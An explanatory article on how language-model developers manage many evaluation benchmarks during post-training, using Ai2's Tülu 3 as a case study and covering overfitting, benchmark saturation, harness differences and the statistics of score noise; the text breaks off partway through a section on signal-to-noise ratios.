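# Ten evaluations or hundreds: managing many benchmarks while a language model is being developed

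## What does it mean to develop a model against ten evaluations, or against hundreds?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, describes three post-training methods in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and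 is rewarded only for correct answers.

Pretraining happens in a few big runs a year, so a team has to fit its improvements into those runs. Post-training can improve more or less continuously, as Lambert notes in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a March 2025 post in the newsletter Interconnects. It can also raise scores a lot. When Ai2 redid the post-training of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, and left most of the pretraining unchanged, the model's average on popular tests rose from 35 to 48.

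### The development loop

Day to day, a team develops a model by repeating a loop. Someone changes one thing, such as adding mathematics problems to the training data or lowering the learning rate. The team trains a model with that change, saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model's state at that moment), scores the checkpoint on a set of tests, and compares the scores with those of the best model so far. If the comparison looks good, the team keeps the change; otherwise it drops the change and tries the next idea. Practitioners call this hill-climbing. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, part of his course on post-training, Lambert tells students that benchmark scores determine everything the course has covered, from the data mix to which checkpoint to release.

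People use the following terms loosely, so we define them here. An evaluation, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a team's collection of evaluations is its suite. A target evaluation is one whose score the team is trying to raise or keep from falling. A development evaluation is one whose scores the team looks at while it is still making decisions. Most development evaluations are also targets, but a team can look at a score without ever acting on it. A held-out evaluation is one whose scores nobody looks at until the decisions are final.

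After a team spends a few hundred rounds keeping whatever raised a score, the final model does somewhat better on those particular questions and formats than on other tests of the same skill. This is overfitting. The team can't detect it from the development scores, because it used those scores to choose what to keep, so it also needs held-out evaluations.

The number of evaluations a team uses can mean the number it runs, the number that guides its decisions, or the number the company publishes at release. An evaluation guides decisions if a bad result would make the team drop a change or hold back a model. The three numbers can be far apart. According to Lambert, laboratories work to raise their scores on a few key evaluations, some of them private, and report a standard public set at the end. His lecture adds that the published subset may not include what the team was training toward.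 Laboratories also don't disclose which public benchmarks they tried to improve on and which they held out, so an outsider can't use the release table to work out which evaluations guided development. Counts of laboratory evaluations, including Lambert's own, which range from "a few" to hundreds, need to be read with these differences in mind.

### Tülu 3, the ten-target case

Ai2 released Tülu 3 on 21 November 2024, after about four months of work. The models are now outdated. Their rivals were GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reasoning models have since saturated the kind of evaluation suite Ai2 used. But Tülu 3 is still an unusually complete record of how a team guides a model's development, because Ai2 published the training data, the code, the intermediate checkpoints and an account of what didn't work.

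In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied their own post-training to Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They chose six skills, picked development evaluations for each, and set aside a second group of evaluations that they called unseen.

| Skill | Development evaluations | Unseen evaluations |
|---|---|---|
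| Knowledge recall | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench (hard subset) |
| Instruction following and chat | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Tülu 3 Safety | none |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH contains competition math problems. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions. IFEval checks whether an answer obeys a constraint that a program can verify, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs". In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

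Lambert speaks of "~10" targets. The table has twelve development rows, but other counts are defensible, because the safety row averages six benchmarks and HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests. The team reported ten rows for the largest model. Because Tülu 3 was an open project, the team also published results on the unseen evaluations, so it published nearly every evaluation it ran.

For the supervised stage, the team first trained Llama 3.1 on the data from their previous project, Tülu 2, to see which skills lagged behind the best models at the time. For each skill, they then built data mixtures and kept the one that did best on that skill, ignoring every other score, which gave them a rough ceiling for each evaluation. They combined these mixtures and repeatedly adjusted the result, adding or removing datasets to improve lagging skills, trimming the very large datasets, and deleting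 training items that overlapped with the tests. They summarized each model's performance as an unweighted average of its twelve scores.

The new mix succeeded by the team's own criteria. At 8 billion parameters, the average score after supervised fine-tuning rose from 48.3 with the Tülu 2 data to 60.1 with the new mix. IFEval rose from 42.3 to 72.8 and MATH from 14.0 to 31.5. TruthfulQA fell from 49.4 to 46.8, a drop the team accepted.

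The team ran about 1,000 checkpoints through the suite over the project, according to Interconnects. Some were intermediate saves or competitors' models, but most came from the team's hundreds of experimental runs. Lambert's rule is to iterate on the smallest model that gives a reliable signal. Around 80% or more of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model and typically took less than a day on 8 or 32 GPUs (the chips that do the training). About 19% used the 70-billion-parameter model and took two to three days each, and only a handful used the largest model. Scores climbed quickly at first and then levelled off, which Lambert concedes partly reflects the choice of evaluations.

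During preference tuning, the team sought the highest average on the development evaluations while also trying to excel at the skills they had targeted, according to Ai2's *Tülu 3*, the announcement that accompanied the release. In the final reinforcement-learning stage, some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4 on GSM8K and others reached 84.8 on IFEval, compared with 87.6 and 82.4 for the released model. The higher-scoring runs tended to do worse on other evaluations, which lowered their average. Yet the team used only two evaluations, MATH and IFEval, to pick the final checkpoint within a run. The number of evaluations guiding decisions therefore varied within one project: one or a few for building a specialist mixture, twelve for the average, and two for choosing the final checkpoint.

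Some of this improvement came with a loss of safety. Between the supervised stage and the release, the 8-billion-parameter model's average rose by 4.5 points, while its safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5.

### What the unseen evaluations showed

Lambert and colleagues did not look at the unseen scores while developing the models. They wrote the prompts for the unseen tests in a separate design process, closer to how people put questions to a chatbot. To limit leakage, they removed any training dataset that overlapped noticeably with an unseen evaluation, whereas for development evaluations they sometimes removed only the matching items if losing the whole dataset would have hurt performance.

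Afterwards they paired one development evaluation with one unseen evaluation for five of the skills. These are the scores of the 8-billion model after supervised fine-tuning and at release:

| Skill (development; unseen) | Development score | Unseen score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recall (MMLU; GPQA) | 65.9 → 68.2 | 31.9 → 35.7 |
| Reasoning (BigBenchHard; AGIEval) | 67.9 → 66.0 | 56.2 → 59.3 |
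| Mathematics (MATH; DeepMind Mathematics) | 31.5 → 43.7 | 32.3 → 35.4 |
| Coding (HumanEval; BigCodeBench) | 86.2 → 83.9 | 11.5 → 7.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval; IFEval-OOD) | 72.8 → 82.4 | 17.6 → 24.3 |
| Average | 64.9 → 68.8 | 29.9 → 32.4 |

On average, the later stages improved scores on tests the team had not used to guide development. The 70-billion model's unseen average also rose, from 41.0 to 44.4. The gains varied by skill. The MATH score rose by 12 points, while the score on its unseen counterpart rose by 3. Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages still improved scores on the harder unseen coding evaluation. This is true for the 70-billion model, but the 8-billion model's score fell at both steps. That evaluation, the hard subset of BigCodeBench, has only 148 problems, so the total fall is about six problems, and some of it may be chance.

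In one experiment, the team removed one data source at a time and retrained the supervised 8-billion-parameter model. I think the resulting comparison gives readers the best single reason to want held-out evaluations.

Removing the mathematics data lowered the score on MATH by 8 points and on DeepMind Mathematics by 9, so the model had learned something from that data that carried over. The "persona" data consisted of synthetic prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the viewpoint of invented people, including 29,980 instructions built on the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests. Removing it lowered the score on IFEval, the development evaluation, from 72.8 to 53.6, but the score on its unseen counterpart, IFEval-OOD, which uses 52 constraints outside IFEval's list, went from 17.6 to 18.0.

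Later training stages raised the IFEval-OOD score to 24.3, so the benchmark is not too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model to show a gain. Judged by the development scores alone, the two datasets would have looked equally good.

Some of the overfitting was simply a matter of formatting. The models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, the typesetting language that MATH often calls for. They kept doing so on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with their step-by-step working and broke the script that extracts the answers.

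The comparison with Meta's own post-trained models is less favorable to Tülu 3 than the headline results. On the development suite, Tülu 3 beats Llama 3.1 Instruct at both sizes, 65.1 to 62.9 and 76.2 to 74.1, and it still leads by more than a point when safety is left out. On the unseen suite, which has no safety test, it trails 34.2 to 36.4 at the smaller size and 47.2 to 51.3 at the larger. Lambert and colleagues call the performance generally comparable and caution that Meta may have used some of the "unseen" tests during its own development. That could explain the reversal, but so could overfitting to the twelve development evaluations, and the published scores don't settle which.

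### Lambert's three claims about larger suites

A person can read twelve scores in a row and form a view. A thousand checkpoints would produce 12,000 scores on twelve evaluations and 300,000 on 300 evaluations. Tülu 3's first step, building a specialist mixture for every target, is manageable for six skills but would take a great deal of work for hundreds of separate targets, unless the team grouped them.

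Lambert's post is where the question of this breadth comes up explicitly. The podcast directory podm8 lists its audio version under 19 March 2025. He makes three claims in it:

- Best practices for models with hundreds of target evaluations, which he says frontier laboratories have, "are far from established".
- Managing and integrating data across numerous evaluations "can be tricky".
- Over-indexing on a single evaluation (giving it too much weight in decisions) will hamper or even block real progress in other areas.

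The first two remarks come from his answer to a question about the biggest bottleneck in a project like Tülu 3. His main answer is computing power. He adds that more people can speed up exploration, but somebody then has to fit all their data into one model without lowering anyone's scores, which he calls tricky. The remark about a single evaluation is elsewhere in the post, at the end of a list of ways in which high-priority training projects fail.

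Lambert is well placed to comment on this, having worked on Tülu 3 and the Olmo models, and he now directs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on frontier AI, according to Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*. But his claims rest on his own experience and on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories, not on a study. He presents the Tülu 3 account partly as a starting point for asking friends at those laboratories how representative it is, which suggests that he wasn't sure. He also gives no numbers for the claim about over-indexing and no example of a project that a single evaluation held back.

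## How many evaluations do laboratories track, and why is there no established practice?

Lambert has given three different numbers. In autumn 2024, he wrote in Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* that laboratories like OpenAI hill-climb on "a few key evaluations". In March 2025, he wrote of hundreds in the Interconnects post about Tülu 3. In his 2026 lecture, he tells students that laboratories hill-climb on "~50 prioritized evals", using almost the same sentence as in 2024 with a new number. The 2026 text of his textbook, the RLHF Book, still has "a few".

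All three could be true of one laboratory. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited 2026 interview, that separate teams work on separate uses of a model. If each team has its own evaluations, the total could reach the hundreds, while the people who assemble the final model follow about fifty and argue over a few. The word "prioritized" suggests that the fifty come from a longer list, and Lambert's textbook mentions that each frontier laboratory has built or bought many more internal evaluations.

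This reading is doubtful because Lambert's 2025 remark compared the hundreds directly with the ten or so benchmarks that the Tülu 3 team used to decide which changes to keep. Taken literally, the hundreds and the fifty are counts of the same thing, and they differ by a factor of four or more. Some of the difference could come from how benchmarks are counted. Tülu 3's twelve development rows become seventeen if its six safety benchmarks count separately, and a suite of fifty rows could grow in the same way. Lambert's figures are informed estimates, and he doesn't explain the change or tie any of the numbers to a particular laboratory.

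### Counts from model releases

Published score tables are easier to check. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts the rows in the tables for two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation* (Chlebus, 2026), a talk on evaluation at the chip maker NVIDIA, gives counts for seven releases.

| Release | Chlebus | Zeng and Papailiopoulos |
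|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 82 (122B model) | 40 (language rows only) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 33 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 26 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 43 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 15 | – |

Chlebus's count is twice that of Zeng and Papailiopoulos for Qwen3.5 but about a third of theirs for Kimi K2.5, so the difference can't be simply that one count is more inclusive.

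Images and video probably explain much of the Qwen gap. The 122-billion-parameter model accepts both, according to NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted only language rows. Part of the difference for Kimi K2.5 may arise because one benchmark can fill several rows. In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's description of its model, the web-search test BrowseComp has three rows: 60.6 in the basic set-up, 74.9 when software manages the model's context (the text it is working from), and 78.4 when the model works as a swarm of agents. Another search test, WideSearch, has two. Moonshot also reported 17 image and video benchmarks, according to the news article *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*.

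If those 17 are among the 43 rows, leaving them out and counting BrowseComp and WideSearch once each gives 23, still eight more than Chlebus's 15. He doesn't give his counting rule, and he may have used a shorter table from the announcement. Without a stated rule, a count of "benchmarks in the release" can evidently be off by a factor of two or three, but all of these counts are in the tens.

A laboratory could assemble hundreds of targets from public benchmarks alone, but a typical model has public scores on far fewer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores from release posts, system cards (developers' reports on a model's abilities and risks), technical reports and leaderboards. By May 2026 they had found 316 benchmarks for 188 models. They found scores for 4,493 of the 59,408 possible combinations of model and benchmark, or about 24 per model. Roughly half of the scores they kept came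 from someone other than the model's developer.

### Counts from inside laboratories

Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that the scores in a release are a small fraction of the evaluations run during development. They are referring to researchers rerunning the same benchmarks on each checkpoint and model variant. This doesn't support Lambert's claim of hundreds of evaluations, because a laboratory could run evaluations all day using only forty benchmarks.

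Chlebus gives a first-hand figure with the same ambiguity. NVIDIA's automated monitors tracked 82 benchmark evaluations across 150 chained computing jobs in two weeks. An "evaluation" here is most likely one run of one benchmark on one model, so the 82 could be twenty benchmarks run about four times each. The 82 are also unlikely to be everything NVIDIA ran, because the much smaller organization behind Tülu 3 produced roughly 12,000 scores in just over four months, an average of about 1,300 every two weeks.

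OpenAI says that its researchers use "rigorous frontier evals" to measure models in different domains, which is compatible with any of Lambert's numbers.

There is therefore good evidence that developers publish tens of evaluations per release, but only weak evidence of how many guide their decisions. A reasonable reading of what Lambert has heard is that developers prioritize about fifty evaluations and have a longer list of lower-priority ones. The claim that they have hundreds of targets may well be correct, but it rests on one informal remark. Even fifty is several times as many as the Tülu 3 project had to manage.

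Lambert also claims that best practice at this breadth is "far from established". This could mean that laboratories haven't found methods that work, or that each has its own methods and nobody has compared them. The usual explanations for the lack of an established practice don't all support the same reading.

### Secrecy

Laboratories are hardly more open about their evaluation suites than about the structure of their training teams, which Lambert calls a closely guarded secret. The Interconnects article *Building on evaluation quicksand* describes how laboratories tune their suites to internal needs and then publish the scores without all the settings that produced them. Lambert mentions rumors that major laboratories write custom prompts for GSM8K and MATH. Some evaluations are entirely private. Lambert gives the example of the data on which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss (its error in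 guessing the next token) as it scaled up the model.

Custom prompts make scores hard to compare, but a bigger problem here is that laboratories conceal which benchmarks they held out. GSM8K and MATH both come with training problems, which Lambert considers very high-quality data. A laboratory that doesn't track GSM8K has a good reason to train on them, while another might avoid them to keep GSM8K as a fair test. Both then publish a GSM8K score, and a reader can't tell which score reflects a skill that carried over to new problems. Lambert and his colleagues knew which evaluations they had used to develop Tülu 3 and which were unseen, so they could compare gains on the two sets. Outsiders can't do this for a frontier model, so they can't tell whether a laboratory's way of managing its suite leads to overfitting.

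Some developers have become more open. According to Chlebus, NVIDIA has published its full evaluation settings with each model since Nemotron 3 Nano, including prompts, sampling and scoring. Other people can use these settings to reproduce a score, but not to learn whether a fall in that score would have made NVIDIA hold the model back.

Secrecy explains why laboratories have no shared practice, but not why any one of them would lack its own, because its staff can see which evaluations they are hill-climbing on.

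### Too few projects to compare

A team can test a learning rate by training two models, but testing a way of managing a whole evaluation suite would require two whole projects. Although Tülu 3 involved about a thousand checkpoints, the team managed its suite in broadly one way throughout, so the project provides only a single observation of how well that approach works.

Suppose one way of managing evaluations leads to a good model in 50% of projects and a better way does so in 70%. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 93 projects using each method to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, but pretraining teams get only a few big runs a year.

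Comparing successive releases doesn't show much about how well a laboratory manages its evaluations, since so much changes between them. Dubois says that perhaps half of OpenAI's specialist teams get their improvements into one model and the other half catch up in the next. A good model is also weak evidence that the team behind it managed its evaluations well. Lambert observes in Interconnects that leaders sometimes impose technical decisions that experiments don't support, and that enough techniques work that these decisions don't always fail.

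This explanation is less convincing for post-training, where Dubois says that a cycle of changes can take days. A laboratory could also apply several rules for choosing a checkpoint to the logged scores of a past project and see which rule's choices did best on held-out evaluations. This would take almost no compute, though it couldn't show what data the team would have collected if it had been watching other scores. Laboratories could therefore test how they choose checkpoints, even if full-scale runs are too scarce to test the whole practice.

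### Different harnesses

A harness is the set of prompts, tools and code used to run a model on an evaluation. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four public code libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with 198 questions. Each library uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures (how random the model's word choices are) range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied these settings for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the difference was not statistically significant because the test is so short.

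The harness matters much more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Longer time limits can also raise scores. Lambert cites reruns of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, in which limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points. His most extreme example is one environment in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one.

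A laboratory can even change its own harness by accident. Chlebus describes a long-document test that NVIDIA ran as a chain of jobs, each with a fixed time window. When a job timed out, the next one retried the unfinished questions. So slow questions could get two or three attempts while quick ones got one, and two runs of the same model produced different scores.

Because evaluation harnesses differ, laboratories can share methods for setting thresholds much more easily than the thresholds themselves. Suppose one laboratory rejects any change that lowers a coding evaluation score by more than two points. Another laboratory can't simply copy that rule, because a two-point fall may be serious in one harness and meaningless in another. It could, however, copy the procedure the first laboratory used to choose two points.

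### Targets that expire

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that the differences between them mean little. Lambert puts that ceiling at 90 to 95% for most evaluations, because some of the official answers are wrong.

Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. Their index, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates it, uses the top five models' scores on a benchmark:

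S = exp(−R²)

R is a normalized measure of the spread among those scores. S is 1 when the five models tie, which makes R 0, and it approaches 0 as their scores move further apart. Saturation counts as high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation by this measure, including 14 with very high saturation.

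Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks released within the past 24 months and in 54.5% of those older than 60 months, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with more test items tended to be less saturated.

At these rates, a team with many evaluations would have a lot of upkeep. If a suite of 300 new evaluations aged in the same way, about 130 would be saturated within two years, or more than one a week. A suite of ten would lose about four, which a few people could handle as they came up. These estimates are rough because Akhtar and colleagues studied public benchmarks and the best models. Private evaluations may last longer, and a benchmark that no longer separates the five best models can still be useful for comparing small experimental ones.

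The benchmarks that laboratories focus on most have changed within a couple of years. In autumn 2024, Interconnects described MMLU as a former focus and GPQA as the likely current one. By then, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had taken a major step toward solving GPQA. The 2026 text of the RLHF Book refers to GPQA's great popularity in the past tense.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024. By February 2026, it barely separated one frontier model from the next. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1% lower than Opus 4.5. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

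Dubois says that evaluations used as targets become "obsolete very quickly" because building an evaluation requires the same two things as reinforcement learning, realistic tasks and a way to grade the answers. A new evaluation therefore also shows teams how to produce training data. Even if a team never trains toward that particular evaluation, he says, it will train on the same type of data. Lambert sees the link getting closer as developers use the same environment code for both training and measurement.

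Of the four explanations, this one best accounts for why practice inside laboratories is unsettled. What a team learns about an evaluation, such as how much its score fluctuates and how much weight it deserves, loses value when the evaluation expires. A general procedure for adding and retiring evaluations could outlast them, but the team would still have to learn from scratch how each replacement behaves.

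### Could laboratories have good practice that outsiders can't see?

Individual laboratories may well have settled practices of their own. At OpenAI, according to Dubois, one team decides which improvements go into the final training run. It also sets up experiments that resemble the final model closely enough for other teams to test their ideas on them, and then carries out the final run. He calls this team the "smoothing function" that keeps the model from being very good in some areas and erratic in others. On this account, OpenAI has a settled division of labor for integration, which Lambert found tricky. Lambert judged in 2025, from the pace of releases, that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini team had skilled technical leads who were managing complexity well. His remark about best practices fits that praise better if he meant that the field has no agreed method.

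Dubois also gives reasons for doubt. He says that most people at laboratories want to improve the model through more training, and that evaluation still gets less attention than data, although this is starting to change. Before a release, opinion inside OpenAI rises and falls. People get excited when a model looks good early on, then notice areas where it underperforms, and the mood at release depends on where the company is in this cycle. Opinion of GPT-5.5 swung more than it did for most models. Some of this is ordinary excitement, but a suite of evaluations with agreed priorities should reduce the swings.

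A laboratory could show whether it has a working practice by publishing, even years late, a dated list of its evaluations from before a training run, marking which were targets, which were held out, and which were guardrails, meaning evaluations that had to stay above a floor. Readers could then compare the list with what the laboratory decided. They could conclude that it had a working practice if it kept the same rules over several releases, apart from replacing saturated evaluations, and that it was improvising if it changed its priorities each time the scores came in.

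Without that cooperation, outsiders could still write private tests of the skills that laboratories advertise and run them on successive versions of a model. If a laboratory manages a broad suite well, gains on the private tests should be about as large as the published gains, and few skills should get worse from one version to the next. More computing power could produce the same pattern even under mediocre management, so the most informative comparisons would be between versions that share a pretrained model.

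Researchers who have worked at two or more frontier laboratories are another source. If they independently described similar procedures for choosing, weighting and retiring evaluations, that would be good evidence of an established but unpublished practice. Lambert's off-the-record conversations are a small start, and based on them he thought in 2025 that no such practice existed.

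## When does a change in score mean the model has changed?

A score can move because the model has changed, or because of noise, which is variation that would appear even if the model were exactly as good as before. A team that rejects any change costing two points on a coding test needs to know how often that score moves two points by itself. Noise comes from four places, and each shows up when a different part of the measurement is repeated:

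- Someone writes a new set of questions of the same kind, and the model finds the new set a little easier or harder.
- The same model answers the same questions again. Most models choose each word partly at random, so some answers change.
- The team trains again with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), or takes a checkpoint saved slightly later.
- The team runs the same model on different hardware or serving software.

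### A limited number of questions

The questions in an evaluation are a sample of all the questions someone could have written to test the skill. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out what follows from this. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is roughly how far the score typically lies from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For 500 questions at 70% correct, the standard error is about 2 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

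The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of its questions. Miller allowed for this and found a standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when the questions are treated as independent. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

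During development, the team mostly cares about the difference between two models. If each score has an independent standard error of about 2 points, the difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The gap must then reach about 5.7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

But both models normally answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to tell them apart. If exactly one model is right on a share d of the questions, and the two scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). For 500 questions:

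| Questions that exactly one model gets right | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 210 (unrelated models at 70%) | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 105 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Statisticians call this a paired comparison. The only extra work is keeping the answers to individual questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the second row is typical, with the paired error of a difference about the same as the error of one score.

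The smaller Tülu 3 model went from solving about 17 of the 148 problems in the unseen coding test to solving about 11. If it lost six problems and gained none, a paired test gives a 3% probability that two equal models would differ so much. If it lost ten and gained four, the probability is 18%. The scores are the same in both cases, so judging whether the model got worse requires the individual answers.

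Miller also calculates that detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time takes 969 questions, assuming no randomness in the answers. His assumptions imply a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, and correcting this gives about 730. With one randomly sampled answer per question, the same formula gives about 3,600. Leading agentic evaluations often have fewer than 1,000 questions, as Wang points out, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100.

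### Different answers to the same questions

While developing Olmo 3, a family of open models released in 2025, Ai2 ran its evaluations three times on each of 14 models. Lambert gives the resulting standard deviations in his lecture. The last column below, calculated from them, shows how large the gap between two single runs must be before random variation in the answers alone would produce it less than 5% of the time.

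| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs | Gap needed between two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 4.1 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 answers | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of 10 runs | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 |

As a practical rule, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise. Inside one laboratory, using that threshold for every benchmark would be too loose for GPQA, where even a three-point gap can be chance, and too strict for MMLU, where a gap of less than one point can be real.

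Other teams report similar amounts of noise. In *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centric model family, almost 90% of results varied by less than a point between runs. The Arabic version of IFEval had a standard deviation of 0.9, close to the Olmo 3 figure, while the noisiest benchmark averaged 3.1. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.1 points for a Gemini model and 2.0 for a Qwen model across repeated runs of HumanEval.

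Agents' scores can be noisier still. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), three models each built the same six web applications five times. Rebuilding the applications gave standard errors of 3.5 to 5 points, compared with 1 to 3 points for regrading the same builds.

A team can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. LiveCodeBench was noisy but took little compute to run, so Ai2 ran it ten times per model, which moved it from the noisy group to the stable one. Averaging K answers per question divides the variance from random answers by K, but it doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

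Averaging works best together with pairing, because pairing reduces the part of the noise that averaging leaves alone. For the 164 problems of HumanEval, Wang estimates the smallest difference that a team can call significant:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Averaging only | 8 points |
| Pairing only | 8 points |
| Pairing and averaging | 2–4 points |

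Wang also compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per question, the difference was 1.7 standard errors in a paired test, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each question's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, which is strong evidence that the runs differ.

Lowering the temperature, so that the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, makes runs agree more without extra computation, but Miller advises against it. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time might then get it right every time, and one that gets it right 40% of the time might always fail, so the score depends more on which questions happen to be in the test. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but more of it came from the questions at 0.2.

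Scores on very small tests stay noisy even when averaged over many answers per question. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, after averaging 32 answers to each. Even a score that never varied would measure performance on only those 30 questions.

### Noise from training and from machines

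A paired test with plenty of answers can show that two models differ, but not that the new training data caused the difference, because the same recipe with another seed also produces a different model. Wang checked this by comparing pairs of models that differed only in their seed. Significant differences appeared more often than chance would produce on one question-answering benchmark, and less often on HellaSwag, which asks models to choose a sensible continuation of a text.

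Random variation between training runs matters most when a team tries many small changes and trains each one once. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran the same training code 693 times and estimated that a check with a single seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

Repeating a large training run just to measure this noise is too expensive, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether it could be estimated from how much scores move between the last checkpoints of a single run. They trained ten models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values, and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores moved more between checkpoints also varied more between these models, with R² (the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for)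 of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. A team can therefore get a usable estimate from checkpoints it has already saved. Accuracy on the science test ARC Challenge fluctuated noticeably, ranging over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model.

The hardware and software that run the model also add variation. Lambert lists batch size (how many requests the software processes together), the way the software splits a model across chips, and small rounding differences that build up over long answers. Bugs can have far larger effects. Three bugs in the serving software vLLM kept the success rate of Kimi K2's tool calls below 20%, and fixing them raised it to 99.9%. Averaging more answers would have made the low score more precise without correcting it.

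A null test can catch such faults by comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. For example, a team can run an old checkpoint through the pipeline after every software update. If its score moves by more than the usual noise, the pipeline has changed, and scores from before and after the update aren't comparable.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

How much noise a team can tolerate depends on how far apart its candidates are. A benchmark that fluctuates by one point is useful if the candidates differ by ten, and nearly useless if they differ by half a point. Heineman and colleagues express this as a ratio:

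signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar amounts of computing

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last checkpoints of one model

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

They tested the ratio on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, with 465 models of 14 sizes (the paper's abstract counts 375). The main experiment copies a decision that pretraining teams often face. A team has two candidate datasets, trains a small model on each, and then trains the large model on the dataset whose small model scored higher. Heineman and colleagues had models trained on 25 datasets at several sizes, so they could check how often this procedure picks the right dataset. They call this rate decision accuracy, and choosing at random would give 50%.

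Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. Their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79 and an R² of 0.63, although a table in the appendix gives 0.57. These are results for choosing between datasets for billion-parameter models using models of 150 million parameters:

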